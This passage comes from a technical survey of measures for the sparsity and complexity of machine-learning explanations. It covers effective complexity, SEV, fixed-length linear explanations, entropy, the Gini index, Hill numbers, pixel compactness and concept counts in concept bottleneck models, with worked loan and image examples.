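There is also no single set of words on which the prediction depends. The gradient ranking kept "mercenaries", "accused" and "plotting" among its 17 words but dropped "coup" and "Equatorial Guinea", which were among the six that integrated gradients kept. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that integrated gradients found the most important group of words without accurately scoring the individual words in it. That could matter to a reader who compares the scores of two words. Both tests explain a single prediction, so they show that the counts can differ but not how often they do.

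### One name for two quantities

Quantus, an open-source toolkit with more than 30 measures for evaluating explanations, includes effective complexity. Its developers credit the measure to Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez but describe it simply as the number of attributions whose absolute value exceeds a threshold.

The toolkit's example notebook, *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb*, fits this description. It sets up the measure with a cut-off of 0.00001 and no loss function or replacement values. According to the accompanying warning, the cut-off is a threshold, and the result may depend on whether the user rescales the attributions or takes their absolute values. The result is 50,176, which is every pixel, for 19 of the 20 images and 50,175 for the other.

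Under the original definition, a score of 50,176 would mean that the classifier's output strayed beyond the tolerance unless every pixel was fixed. In Quantus it means only that no pixel's attribution fell below a very low threshold. The two are easier to confuse because both call the cut-off epsilon, but the original applies it to the loss and Quantus applies it to the size of an attribution.

The choice of version can change a paper's conclusions. On the news text, the original measure found 17, 13 and 6, but a threshold count with a very low threshold would produce a three-way tie at 25. *DocXEval* uses the name "effective complexity" for a measure that needs both the model and replacement values, and the survey by Subhash and colleagues also gives the original definition. In *DocXEval*, effective complexity did not correlate with the threshold fraction, which suggests that the two versions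 would often rank explanations differently.

The Quantus developers warn that the original authors have not verified Quantus's implementations, which may differ from the published versions. But they also ask users to cite those authors, so a paper can cite Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez for a number that their definition would not produce. If a paper reports effective complexity with a threshold but no loss or replacement distribution, the number is probably a threshold count.

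### The fewest changes that reverse a decision

Effective complexity works down a ranking, so it can miss a smaller set of features that would do equally well. Sun and colleagues' count of the features that reverse a decision, which they call the Sparse Explanation Value or SEV, needs no ranking. It compares the applicant with a reference point, usually a borrower with typical values, and considers every mixture of the two. There are two versions:

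- **SEV+** starts from the reference borrower and counts the fewest of the applicant's values that turn an approval into a refusal.
- **SEV−** starts from the applicant and counts the fewest typical values that turn the refusal into an approval.

In the example, the reference borrower has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a loan of $5,000 to $10,000. The applicant rents, has only a high-school education and wants to borrow more than $10,000. The predictions match a simple rule that a borrower is high-risk if the loan exceeds $10,000, or if the borrower both rents and has only a high-school education.

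Giving the reference borrower the larger loan is enough to make the prediction high-risk, so SEV+ is 1. Giving the applicant the smaller loan doesn't make her low-risk, because she still rents and has no degree. One of those must change as well, so SEV− is 2. An explanation that mentioned only the loan size would give a correct reason for the refusal, but it would be poor advice because a smaller loan alone wouldn't get her approved.

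If a model simply adds up contributions, the attributions give both values. In the ten-feature loan example, adding the applicant's missing credit history to the average borrower gives exactly the bank's limit of 40%, which is still an approval, so SEV+ is 2. Giving her a typical credit history lowers her estimate from 51% to 31%, so SEV− is 1. Both work like coverage counts, except that they stop at the bank's cut-off, which is better justified than stopping at 80% or 95% of the total. Neither count can include her steady job, though, because it lowered her risk.

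For other models, finding the minimum requires a search. With 20 features, there are 1,350 possible sets of one to three features to change, and 21,699 sets of up to five. With 100 features, there are about 79 million sets of up to five. Sun and colleagues can limit the search to five to seven changes because they don't consider longer explanations sparse. Most of the minimums they found were so low that the search took milliseconds.

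The result also depends on the reference point. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with a typical first-time borrower, who also has no credit history and whose estimate is 40%. The applicant's loan size alone is now enough for a refusal, and so is the fact that she rents. SEV+ falls from 2 to 1, and the missing credit history drops out of the explanation because the two borrowers share it. Neither version of SEV can include a fact that the applicant has in common with the reference.

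Sun and colleagues prefer typical values to the smallest change that would cross the cut-off. They cite experiments in which people who invented their own "what if" cases chose clear examples of the other class over borderline ones. They also define a restricted version of SEV− that leaves out features such as age, which an applicant can't change. Excluding features can never lower the count, and sometimes no permitted change reverses the decision.

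### Fixing the length in advance

The opposite approach is to choose the number of features first and then look for the most accurate explanation of that length. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) develop it for linear explanations, which are formulas that add up weighted conditions. They start from strict explanations, which can be long because they must name enough features to guarantee the prediction whatever the values of the others. In their illustration, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six conditions, including citizenship, income and length of employment. Two of the six, an income of at least 65,000 and debts of at most 30% of income, might be enough to predict approval with an error of 2%, meaning that 2% of applicants who meet both would still be refused.

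Koriche and colleagues call this the relevance error. A list of conditions doesn't show which way each one pushed the result, so they replace it with a formula. In another of their examples, a model sets a borrower's interest rate at 8%. A two-term explanation attributes −3 points to the borrower's low debts and +11 to a short credit history. The formula must meet two requirements:

- It has at most *k* non-zero weights.
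- It gives exactly the model's output for the case it explains, which the researchers call anchoring.

The constant term counts toward *k* if it isn't zero, so a limit of five may leave room for only four conditions. Each condition is a yes-or-no statement such as "income of at least 65,000", and one numerical feature can supply several of them. Koriche and colleagues justify small values of *k* by citing psychological findings that people can handle only four or five interacting items at once.

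Anchoring can distort the weights in a short explanation. If the formula must match the output exactly, the effects of the features it omits have to go into the constant or into the features it names. A feature's weight in a three-term explanation may therefore differ from its contribution in a full list.

Minimising the relevance error exactly is computationally intractable for neural networks. There are too many sets of features to try, and judging even one set means counting over an exponential number of possible inputs. Koriche and colleagues instead minimise the fidelity error, which is the average squared gap between the formula and the model over randomly altered copies of the input. A locality setting σ controls how similar the copies are to the original. For this way of generating copies, they prove that

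relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^*k* × fidelity error

The multiplier comes from the chance that an altered copy still matches the original on all *k* features. Relevance error is measured only on these matching copies, and in the worst case they account for all the fidelity error. With *k* = 5, the multiplier is 32 when σ is 0 and every possible input is equally likely. It drops to 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3, so the guarantee is strong only for a small neighbourhood around the input. The guarantee also works in only one direction, so this method may overlook an explanation that has a low relevance error but a high fidelity error.

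For five terms chosen from 100, with a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theoretical bound requires about 2.9 million runs of the model, though much smaller samples worked in practice. Koriche and colleagues offer an exact solver and a faster approximate one. The exact solver finishes within seconds on small and medium problems but can't prove that its answer is the best on the largest ones. The two solvers' relevance errors rarely differed by more than a few hundredths.

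Both solvers had lower relevance errors than LIME, which respected the limit on length but did not reproduce the model's output for the case being explained. MAPLE, which uses a random forest to help fit a local formula, regularly exceeded the limit. SHAP has the anchoring property only if it keeps every feature. In the loan table, the model's estimate is 51%, but the average plus the top two contributions gives 52.5%, and the average plus the top three gives 45%. Anchors, which explains predictions with rules, lengthens a rule until it is accurate enough, with no guarantee about its final length.

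Once *k* is fixed, we can't learn anything about the model from the number of features. Two models explained with at most five terms will both have short explanations, and we can tell that one explanation is much worse only from its error.

### What the numbers guarantee

The measures are more alike than their definitions suggest. SEV+ is close to effective complexity, but it uses a single reference point instead of random values, checks for a reversed decision instead of measuring the loss, and searches every set of features instead of ranking the features. Koriche and colleagues' method also searches for the best set, but it fixes the set's size and minimises the error. The results for the loan applicant, under the assumptions above, are as follows.

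| Measure | Count | What it guarantees | Cost | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count at 5% | 5 | Nothing about how the model responds to changes | No further model runs | Threshold |
| Effective complexity, tolerance of 5 points | 4 | A small average error when the other features vary | A batch of runs for each step down the ranking | Ranking, tolerance, replacement values |
| SEV+ | 2 | These values turn the reference borrower's approval into a refusal | A search over sets of features | Reference point |
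| SEV− | 1 | Typical values for these features turn the refusal into an approval | A search over sets of features | Reference point |
| Linear explanation with *k* terms | At most *k* | A limit on the average error near the applicant | A sample of nearby inputs and an optimisation | *k*, size of the neighbourhood |

All five counts can be correct at once. Someone who wants to know why the bank refused her may need only one or two features, but predicting the model's estimate to within 5 points takes four.

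Effective complexity depends on the replacement values, just as a simpler count depends on its threshold. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez allow the free features to vary either independently of the fixed ones or consistently with them. In attribution B, nine small features might be overlapping records of one fact. If they vary consistently, fixing one of the nine settles the other eight, and effective complexity can be two, compared with as many as ten if they vary independently. Even with consistent values, the count can include duplicates. If two copies of the same fact both rank near the top, the calculation fixes both before it reaches the next feature.

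Independent replacement can also create inputs that nobody would submit, such as a news story with six sensible words in a string of random ones. The model may then react more to the strangeness of the input than to the loss of information. *DocXEval* tried several ways of blanking out text, layout and images, and chose the ones that harmed the model's performance least, reasoning that any extra harm probably came from unfamiliar inputs. This is sensible, but it is likely to lower effective complexity too, because a model that reacts less to the replacements will meet the tolerance with fewer features fixed. The procedure also alters 1% of the feature groups at a time where it can, which saves computation but makes the count less precise. In a document with 2,000 groups, each step covers 20, so the result can't distinguish an explanation that needs three groups from one that needs fifteen.

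## When do entropy and the Gini index disagree with the count?

A threshold makes every feature either significant or not, so a share of 0.06 adds as much to the count as a share of 0.60. Entropy and the Gini index use the size of every share instead. Subhash and colleagues call this a "soft" view of which features an explanation includes. Both measures can rank explanations differently from the count and from each other.

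### Entropy complexity

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the result of a random draw is. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, apply it to the shares:

entropy complexity = −(*s*₁ ln *s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ ln *s*ₖ), with *k* running up to *K*

Entropy measures how uncertain the result is when one feature is picked at random, with a probability equal to its share. Features with a share of zero add nothing to the entropy. If one feature has all the importance, the pick is certain and the entropy is 0. If all *K* features have equal shares, the entropy is at its maximum, ln *K*. C has four equal features, so its entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). B has an entropy of 1.55 nats and A has 1.63.

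By entropy, C is simpler than B, although B has only one significant feature at the 5% threshold and C has four. The count leaves out B's nine small features, which have 40% of the importance but contribute 80% of the entropy. In A, the four features with shares of 0.01 to 0.03 have 7% of the importance and contribute 17% of the entropy.

Entropy can also rise when researchers combine explanations. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one method gives all the importance to the first of two features and another gives it all to the second. Each explanation has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two features. Because averaging is a common way to reduce noise, Bhatt and colleagues developed procedures that combine explanations without raising the entropy. For one image of a handwritten digit, the entropy was 3.69 nats with the simplest single method and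 3.21 with their best combination.

Entropy depends on how much of the list goes into the formula. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compare explanations made of words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The lists differ in length, so Sun et al. cut those for each text to the same length and recalculate the shares. If we do this to our three attributions and keep the top four features, B scores 0.67, A 1.24 and C 1.39, so C goes from the simplest of the three to the most complex. B's score falls the most because the cut removes six of its nine small features. Entropy needs no threshold, but limiting the length of the list can affect the result as much as a threshold would.

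### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of income or wealth. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies it to absolute attributions. The index is 0 when all features have equal shares and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has all the attribution. A higher Gini index therefore means a simpler explanation, whereas higher entropy means a more complex one. Papers that report both, such as *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, have to tell readers whether a high value of each score means a simple or a complex explanation.

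The usual formula sorts the features from smallest to largest. Sorting them from largest to smallest gives an equivalent version that is easier to interpret:

average rank = 1 × (largest share) + 2 × (second largest) + … + *K* × (smallest)

Gini index = 1 − (2 × average rank − 1) / *K*

The average rank is 2.41 in A, so the Gini index is 1 − 3.82/10, or 0.62. The average rank is 3.00 in B and 2.50 in C.

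| Measure | A | B | C | Simplest to most complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant features at 5% | 5 | 1 | 4 | B, C, A |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.39 | C, B, A |
| Gini index | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 | A, C, B |

Each measure ranks a different explanation as the simplest. A is the most complex by count and by entropy but narrowly the simplest by the Gini index, because 80% of its importance is in its top three features. B is the most complex by the Gini index because 40% of its importance is in small features with an average rank of six.

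Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index to test whether adversarial training produces sparser explanations. This method trains a model on inputs altered slightly to mislead it, usually to make it harder to fool. They proved that, in single-layer networks, adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of features that are only weakly related to the answer. In experiments on five datasets, it raised the average Gini index by 0.06 to 0.17, while accuracy fell by 0.6% to 4.7%. A standard penalty on the size of the weights did about as well on the two tabular datasets, but it raised the index by at most 0.022 on the three image datasets.

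### Putting counts and entropy on one scale

It is hard to say what a difference of 0.2 nats means. Ecologists have a similar problem when they describe how many species live in a habitat, since a plain count gives a species seen once the same weight as one seen a thousand times. Many of them use Hill numbers, which convert an uneven mixture into an equivalent number of equally common species. For an explanation, the formula is

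Hill number of order *q* = (*s*₁^*q* + … + *s*ₖ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

The sum covers only features with non-zero shares. An explanation with a Hill number of 4 is as spread out, at that order, as one with four equal features. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020) give the main cases in *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity*. The Hill number at order 0 is the count of non-zero features, and at order 2 it is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. The formula is undefined at order 1, but the result approaches e raised to the power of the entropy as *q* approaches 1. As *q* grows without limit, the result approaches one divided by the largest share.

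| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (non-zero count) | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 (from entropy) | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 (from squared shares) | 3.9 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Infinite (from the largest share) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

C stays at four at every order because its features are equal. For A and B, the order determines how much the small features matter. B's nine small features supply 90% of the sum in the formula at order 0, 40% at order 1 and 5% at order 2. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* also notes that order 2 strongly discounts rare species. B becomes simpler than C at an order of about 1.2, and the ranking from simplest to most complex reverses from C, A, B at order 0 to B, A, C at order 2. Like a threshold, the order controls the influence of small features, but its effect is gradual. No order gives B a value below 1.7, whereas the 5% threshold gives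 it a count of one.

Hill numbers of every order also satisfy the replication principle, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* describes this principle as the requirement that diversity should double when two collections with the same distribution but no shared types are pooled. Entropy doesn't meet this requirement, since going from four equal features to eight raises it by only half, from 1.39 to 2.08 nats. Nunes and colleagues compare treating entropy as diversity to reporting a sphere's radius as its volume.

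Published entropies are easier to interpret when converted to a number of equally important features. Bhatt and colleagues explained a model that predicts sepsis from 17 measurements of a patient. The entropy of SHAP's explanations averaged 2.33 nats, equivalent to about 10 equally important measurements. A more stable method, which combines the SHAP values of similar patients, averaged 2.61 nats, or about 14 measurements. In the digit example, the reduction from 3.69 to 3.21 nats is equivalent to going from 40 pixels to 25.

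Hill numbers still treat all features as completely distinct, a limitation that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out for species. If B's nine small features are overlapping records of one fact, its Hill number of order 1 should be 2.0 instead of 4.7.

### Six criteria for a measure of sparsity

One way to choose between the measures is to decide in advance how a good one should behave. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, set out six criteria and used them to compare 15 measures from signal processing. The first four come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality, so the names refer to wealth. The verdicts below are for measures of attributions, with the threshold set on the share. Where a criterion requires a change, a measure fails if it ever stays the same or moves in the wrong direction.

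| Criterion | Requirement | Threshold count | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving importance from a larger feature to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling | Multiplying every attribution by the same number changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every feature lowers sparsity, unless all are equal | No | Yes | Yes |
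| Cloning | Joining the list to an exact copy of itself changes nothing | No | No | Yes |
| Bill Gates | Once a feature is large enough, making it larger raises sparsity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Babies | Adding a feature with zero importance raises sparsity | No | No | Yes |

By the Robin Hood criterion, the threshold count can move in the wrong direction. Suppose that in A we move 0.02 of the importance from the existing-debts feature to the telephone feature, which had none. Existing debts drop from 0.05 to 0.03 and no longer pass the 5% threshold, so the count falls from five to four, even though the importance is now more evenly spread. Entropy rises from 1.63 to 1.66 and the Gini index falls from 0.62 to 0.60, both correctly indicating a less sparse explanation.

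Of the 15 measures Hurley and Rickard compare, only the Gini index meets all six criteria. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the values with the square root of the sum of their squares, fails only Cloning. Two formulas called Shannon entropy fail every criterion, but Bhatt and colleagues use neither. One squares the values first, and the other doesn't convert them to shares.

Like the Gini index, ln *K* minus the entropy meets all six criteria. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring*, analyse a quantity that equals this difference for shares. They find that it meets the first four criteria, but their text and table give different results for Bill Gates and Babies. Two theorems in Hurley and Rickard's paper show that it meets both. Any measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling must also meet Bill Gates, and if it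 meets Cloning as well, it must meet Babies.

*Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (2023) proves the same for its PQ Index, which compares two ways of adding up the values. When its two settings are 1 and 2, the index equals 1 − √(*D*/*K*), where *D* is the Hill number of order 2. Of our three attributions, B is the sparsest by this index, C by Cao and colleagues' measure, and A by the Gini index. So the three measures rank different explanations as the simplest, even though they all meet all six criteria.

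The measures disagree because none of the three attributions is more concentrated than another throughout the ranking. When the shares are added from the largest down, B leads after one feature (0.60), A after two (0.65) and three (0.80), and C after four (1.00). If one explanation's running total is never behind another's and is ahead at least once, a series of Robin Hood transfers can turn the first explanation into the second, so every measure that meets the Robin Hood criterion must score the first as simpler. A threshold count may still disagree, because many equal features can all fall below the threshold and give a count of zero.

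A researcher can therefore compare the running totals before choosing a measure. If they don't cross, entropy and the Gini index will agree for explanations with the same number of inputs. If they cross, the ranking depends on whether the early or late part of the list matters more, which none of the six criteria specifies.

### Do the criteria suit a reader?

Hurley and Rickard wrote the criteria for signals, and two of them make less sense for explanations. Under the Babies criterion, adding irrelevant features should make an explanation simpler. When *m* of *K* features share the importance equally, the Gini index is 1 − *m*/*K*, so adding ten inputs with no importance to C raises its score from 0.6 to 0.8, although the reader still sees the same four items. The entropy stays at 1.39 nats, but *DocXEval* normalises it by dividing by ln *K*, and that value falls from 0.60 to 0.46.

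Some researchers want this behaviour. *Explanation Space* (2024), which studies explanations for time series, proposes a sparsity measure that must rise when an explanation gains zeros. That seems reasonable for describing how selective a method is, since picking four inputs out of 20 is more selective than picking four out of 10, but the more selective explanation isn't necessarily easier to read.

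The zeros can also come from the way the data are stored. One dataset Chalasani and colleagues used describes mushrooms by 22 properties, which one-hot encoding turns into 120 columns. Only 22 columns are non-zero for any one mushroom. If the method compares the mushroom with a baseline of all zeros, the other 98 columns get no attribution, and the Gini index can't fall below 0.82 even if all 22 properties matter equally. Chalasani and colleagues recognised that sparse data raise the score and compared changes in the index between models instead of its level.

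The Gini index satisfies cloning, which means that duplicating every input leaves it unchanged. If C had eight equal features out of 20 inputs instead of four out of ten, its Gini index would still be 0.6, though the reader would have twice as many features to get through. Its Hill number would rise from four to eight at every order, as the replication principle requires. No measure can satisfy both properties, because cloning requires the value to stay the same after this doubling.

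Hurley and Rickard justify Cloning by arguing that sparsity should stabilize as more values are drawn from the same source. They drew sets of increasing size from one probability distribution, and only three of the 15 measures stabilized, including the Gini index. That is a good property if the number of values depends on how long someone recorded a signal. But in an explanation, every extra item is something more to read, and Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is debatable for some applications.

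Neither problem arises when the explanations being compared have the same number of inputs. When the numbers differ, multiplying 1 minus the Gini index by *K* corrects for the difference. The result equals 2 × average rank − 1, which is 3.8 for A, 5.0 for B and 4.0 for C. It stays the same when zeros are added, doubles when every entry is duplicated, and equals *m* for *m* equal features. It also shows that the same change in the index represents more features when the input is larger. Adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 for both mushrooms and handwritten digits, which is equivalent to about 7 fewer equally important columns for the mushrooms and about 47 fewer equally important pixels, out of 784, for the digits.

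Even the Robin Hood criterion is debatable. An explanation with shares of 0.90 and 0.10 may be easier to summarise than one with 0.50 and 0.50, because it has an obvious main reason. But both explanations have two items, and a person who reads both items may spend just as long on each explanation. User studies would need to test whether any of these scores match people's own ratings.

Until such studies settle the matter, reporting a count with a measure of concentration makes some failures visible. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) reports the Gini index and the fraction of words whose scores reach 0.1 in absolute value. In that paper, a low fraction is desirable unless it is zero, which means that no word stood out. An explanation that spread its scores evenly over a long text would have a fraction of zero, which might seem ideal, but its Gini index would also be zero, revealing the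 problem.

### Scattered and clustered pixels

Entropy, the Gini index and Hill numbers ignore where the features are, just as the count does. Hurley and Rickard treat it as a basic requirement that reordering the values never changes the sparsity. This requirement makes sense for the columns of a loan application, but not for an image. If we randomly shuffle the pixels of a heat map that highlights a bird, the result looks like static but gets exactly the same scores.

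Researchers therefore often inspect the images as well. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) removed up to 70% of an image classifier's weights with little change in its accuracy. The Gini index of its heat maps peaked at 10% or 20% removal, depending on the explanation method, and then levelled off. The maps looked more sharply focused on the object at 10% to 30% removal, and background noise returned at 50% or more. Suwal and colleagues consider the two results consistent, but the index alone couldn't have shown whether the importance was on the object or in the background.

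Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness, or MST-C, is an attempt to measure the arrangement itself. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, calculate it as follows:

1. Take the absolute attributions and keep the top 20% of pixels, which is about 10,000 in a 224 by 224 image.
2. Link each of these pixels to its 500 nearest neighbours among them.
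3. Find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that still connects every pixel.
4. Divide the number of pixels by the length of the tree. The result is high when the pixels are close together.
5. Draw the smallest outline without inward bends that encloses all the pixels, called the convex hull, and divide by the square root of its area.

compactness = (number of pixels / length of the tree) × (1 / √area of the hull)

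A constant then puts the scores on a convenient scale. If four equally important pixels form a two-by-two block, the tree has a length of 3 and the hull has an area of 1, so the compactness is 1.33 before scaling. If the same pixels are at the corners of a square 100 pixels wide, the tree has a length of 300 and the hull has an area of 10,000, and the compactness is 10,000 times lower. The threshold count, entropy and Gini index are the same in both cases.

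Mesgari and colleagues tested compactness on 250 photographs. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which produce grainy, pixel-level maps, scored between 116 and 122 across three networks. Grad-CAM, which typically computes a coarse 7 by 7 grid and enlarges it to the image's size, scored 198 on one network and 265 on another. Compactness generally rose with the Gini index, with a correlation as high as 0.85 for one combination of method and network, and fell as entropy rose. So entropy and the Gini index capture some of the difference between a tidy map and a noisy one.

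Entropy and the Gini index can also fail to reflect compactness. Two integrated-gradients maps had similar entropies, 9.13 and 9.21 nats, but compactness scores of 117 and 106. In another pair, the map with the higher Gini index (0.88 against 0.83) was less compact, scoring 122 against 148. A third pair had almost the same "effective complexity", 50,172 and 50,176, but compactness scores of 161 and 125. This pair is weaker evidence because the researchers used the Quantus version of effective complexity, which counts the pixels above a threshold, and nearly every pixel in both images was above it.

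MST-C doesn't replace the count. It always keeps the same fraction of pixels, so it can't show whether the importance is concentrated in 50 of them or spread over all 10,000. It also treats a pixel that barely makes the top 20% the same as the strongest one. The ranking of explanation methods stayed fairly stable when Mesgari and colleagues varied that cut-off, although Grad-CAM's scores changed considerably. Because the hull has to enclose all the kept pixels, a clear explanation that highlights two birds at opposite ends of a photograph would get a low score.

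A compact map isn't necessarily correct. The scores didn't consistently correlate with faithfulness, or with whether the highlighted pixels fell on the right object. They are also biased toward blobs. When Mesgari and colleagues made one method's maps progressively coarser, the highest score went to a much blurrier map than the one they thought looked best. They argue that large connected areas are still legible when blurry, but they haven't tested this with users.

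## What changes when concepts are counted instead of input features?

Someone explaining how they recognised a cardinal in a photograph would mention its red feathers and crest rather than individual pixels. Some models give explanations in terms of properties like these, called concepts. Counting concepts avoids the worst problems of counting pixels. However, a concept such as "red crest" is a model's prediction about an image rather than a recorded fact like the size of a loan, and its name may not describe what the model detected.

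### Models that predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model first scores how strongly each concept appears in the image. Then, for each possible answer (or class), it multiplies the scores by that class's own weights and adds up the results. It picks the class with the highest total. If "red crest" has a score of 3 and a weight of 0.5 for cardinals, it adds 1.5 to the cardinal total. Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. The concept scores are the "bottleneck" because all information about the image has to pass through them.

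The list of contributions describes the second stage exactly, whereas LIME only approximates a model. The first stage is still a black box, as De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*.

Early concept bottleneck models needed people to label the concepts in thousands of images. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) avoided this by using the language model GPT-3 to list the features that distinguish each class. They then trained the concept scores with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their method, LF-CBM, kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, which they considered few enough for the decisions to remain interpretable.

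De Santis and colleagues instead use a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from an existing image classifier. GPT-4.1 names each concept after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't. It also labels up to about 1,000 images per concept, and the researchers use these labels to train the first stage of their model, M-CBM.

### Two ways to count concepts

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proposed the Number of Effective Concepts, or NEC:

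NEC = number of non-zero weights / number of classes

NEC is an average, and a few classes in their own models used noticeably more concepts than the rest. It also describes the model and not any particular decision. De Santis and colleagues therefore introduced the Number of Contributing Concepts, or NCC, which applies the coverage count to each decision:

contribution = |concept score × weight for the class|

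NCC = average number of concepts whose contributions cover 95% of the total

The two counts differ when a class includes images that look quite different from each other. De Santis and colleagues mention pineapples, which may be growing in a field or already peeled. Suppose a model has six concepts for "pineapple", each with a weight of 1, so that a concept's contribution is the size of its score.

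| Concept | Contribution, pineapple in a field | Contribution, pineapple in slices |
|---|---|---|
| Spiky leaves | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Brown, scaly skin | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Bare soil | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Yellow rings | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Wet, fibrous flesh | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| White plate | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The class has six effective concepts, but three of them cover 96% of the total in either photo, so each decision has three contributing concepts. The absent concepts still contribute a little because the model rescales every score to average zero, which makes their scores slightly negative. At 100% coverage, both photos would therefore need all six. De Santis and colleagues prove that NCC always equals NEC at full coverage if no concept score is exactly zero.

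A limit on NEC also limits the total number of concepts a model can use. With three classes and an NEC of 5, that total is at most 15. On a dataset of skin lesions with seven classes, M-CBM used 29 concepts at an NEC of 5, with 69.4% accuracy, and 47 concepts at an NCC of 5, with 72.8% accuracy. The gap in accuracy was smaller on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, where the model used 253 concepts at an NEC of 5, with 72.5% accuracy, and 271 at an NCC of 5, with 73.7% accuracy.

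De Santis and colleagues average NCC over every class for every image, including classes the model didn't choose. For a photo of a bus, the six pineapple concepts might each contribute 0.1, and it would take all six to cover 95% of their total. Nobody would ask to see this explanation, but it raises the average. The researchers note that NCC can also be computed for the predicted class alone, which would be closer to what a reader sees.

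### Accuracy at five concepts

Using fewer concepts usually lowers accuracy, so a fair comparison has to hold the count constant. De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and DN-CBM. VLG-CBM, from Srivastava and colleagues, uses an object detector to find concepts that a language model has suggested. DN-CBM, which Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Discover-then-Name*, uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from CLIP. On CUB, the ordinary classifier that supplied M-CBM's concepts was 76.7% accurate.

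| Method | Accuracy at an NCC of 5 | Average accuracy at six NCC levels from 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| VLG-CBM (modified) | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% |
| DN-CBM (better of two versions) | 48.1% | 66.2% |

With five contributing concepts, M-CBM is three percentage points less accurate than the black box and more than 15 points more accurate than LF-CBM. Averaged over the six levels, its lead over LF-CBM is only three points. Oikarinen and colleagues had reported 74.3% accuracy for LF-CBM on the same dataset with 25 to 35 weights per class, so LF-CBM's weakness is specific to short explanations.

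Showing only the top concepts from a longer list doesn't solve this problem. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained without a limit, kept the five largest weights for each class and set the rest to zero. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's decisions, but only 0.12% of those made by a VLG-CBM model trained to use five concepts per class. A five-concept explanation can thus be nearly complete for one model and omit much of what affects another's decisions.

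### Concepts with random names

The main objection to these counts is that they don't depend on what the concepts mean. De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing every concept name in VLG-CBM with "bird" and a random word, as in "bird pizza", and then training the model. Both this model and the version with real names came close to the black box's accuracy with about 1.5 contributing concepts per decision, so their explanations would rank best of all if judged by the count alone.

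This happened because VLG-CBM, when labelling its training images, assigns each concept to particular classes and searches for it only in images of those classes. If "bird pizza" is assigned only to cardinals, the detector can find it only in photos of cardinals, and a model that learns to recognise "bird pizza" has more or less learned to recognise cardinals. In the most extreme case, each species would have one concept and the count would be one, but the explanation would only repeat the predicted species under another name.

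Even a first stage with no training at all can support accurate predictions. Suppose the underlying network describes each image with *d* numbers, and the model computes *k* "concepts" from them using random weights. Srivastava and colleagues prove a limit on how badly a linear formula based on these random concepts can approximate one based on the original numbers:

expected squared error ≤ constant × (1 − *k*/*d*) for *k* below *d*, and 0 otherwise

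With as many random concepts as original numbers, the second stage can undo the mixing and recover everything the network knew.

That result allows the second stage to use every concept. Srivastava and colleagues proposed NEC partly because limiting the number of weights makes the mixing harder to undo. The limit works better for some networks than for others. On CUB, with an NEC of 5, random concepts computed from CLIP reached 25% accuracy, while random concepts computed from a network that had already learned to classify the birds reached 69%, above the 54% for LF-CBM.

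### Information leakage

These results are examples of information leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the answer that the concepts themselves don't. Suppose a model scores "red beak" at 0.9 for cardinals and 0.8 for every other bird with a red beak. Both scores correctly indicate a red beak, but the second stage can use the difference to identify cardinals. The explanation would then attribute to the beak something the model detected elsewhere in the image.

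*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind, called task leakage, from inter-concept leakage, in which the score for one concept carries extra information about another. Both can be measured if the true concept labels are available. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares how much the predicted concepts reveal about the answer, and about each other, with how much the true concepts reveal. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for task leakage, while a model called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

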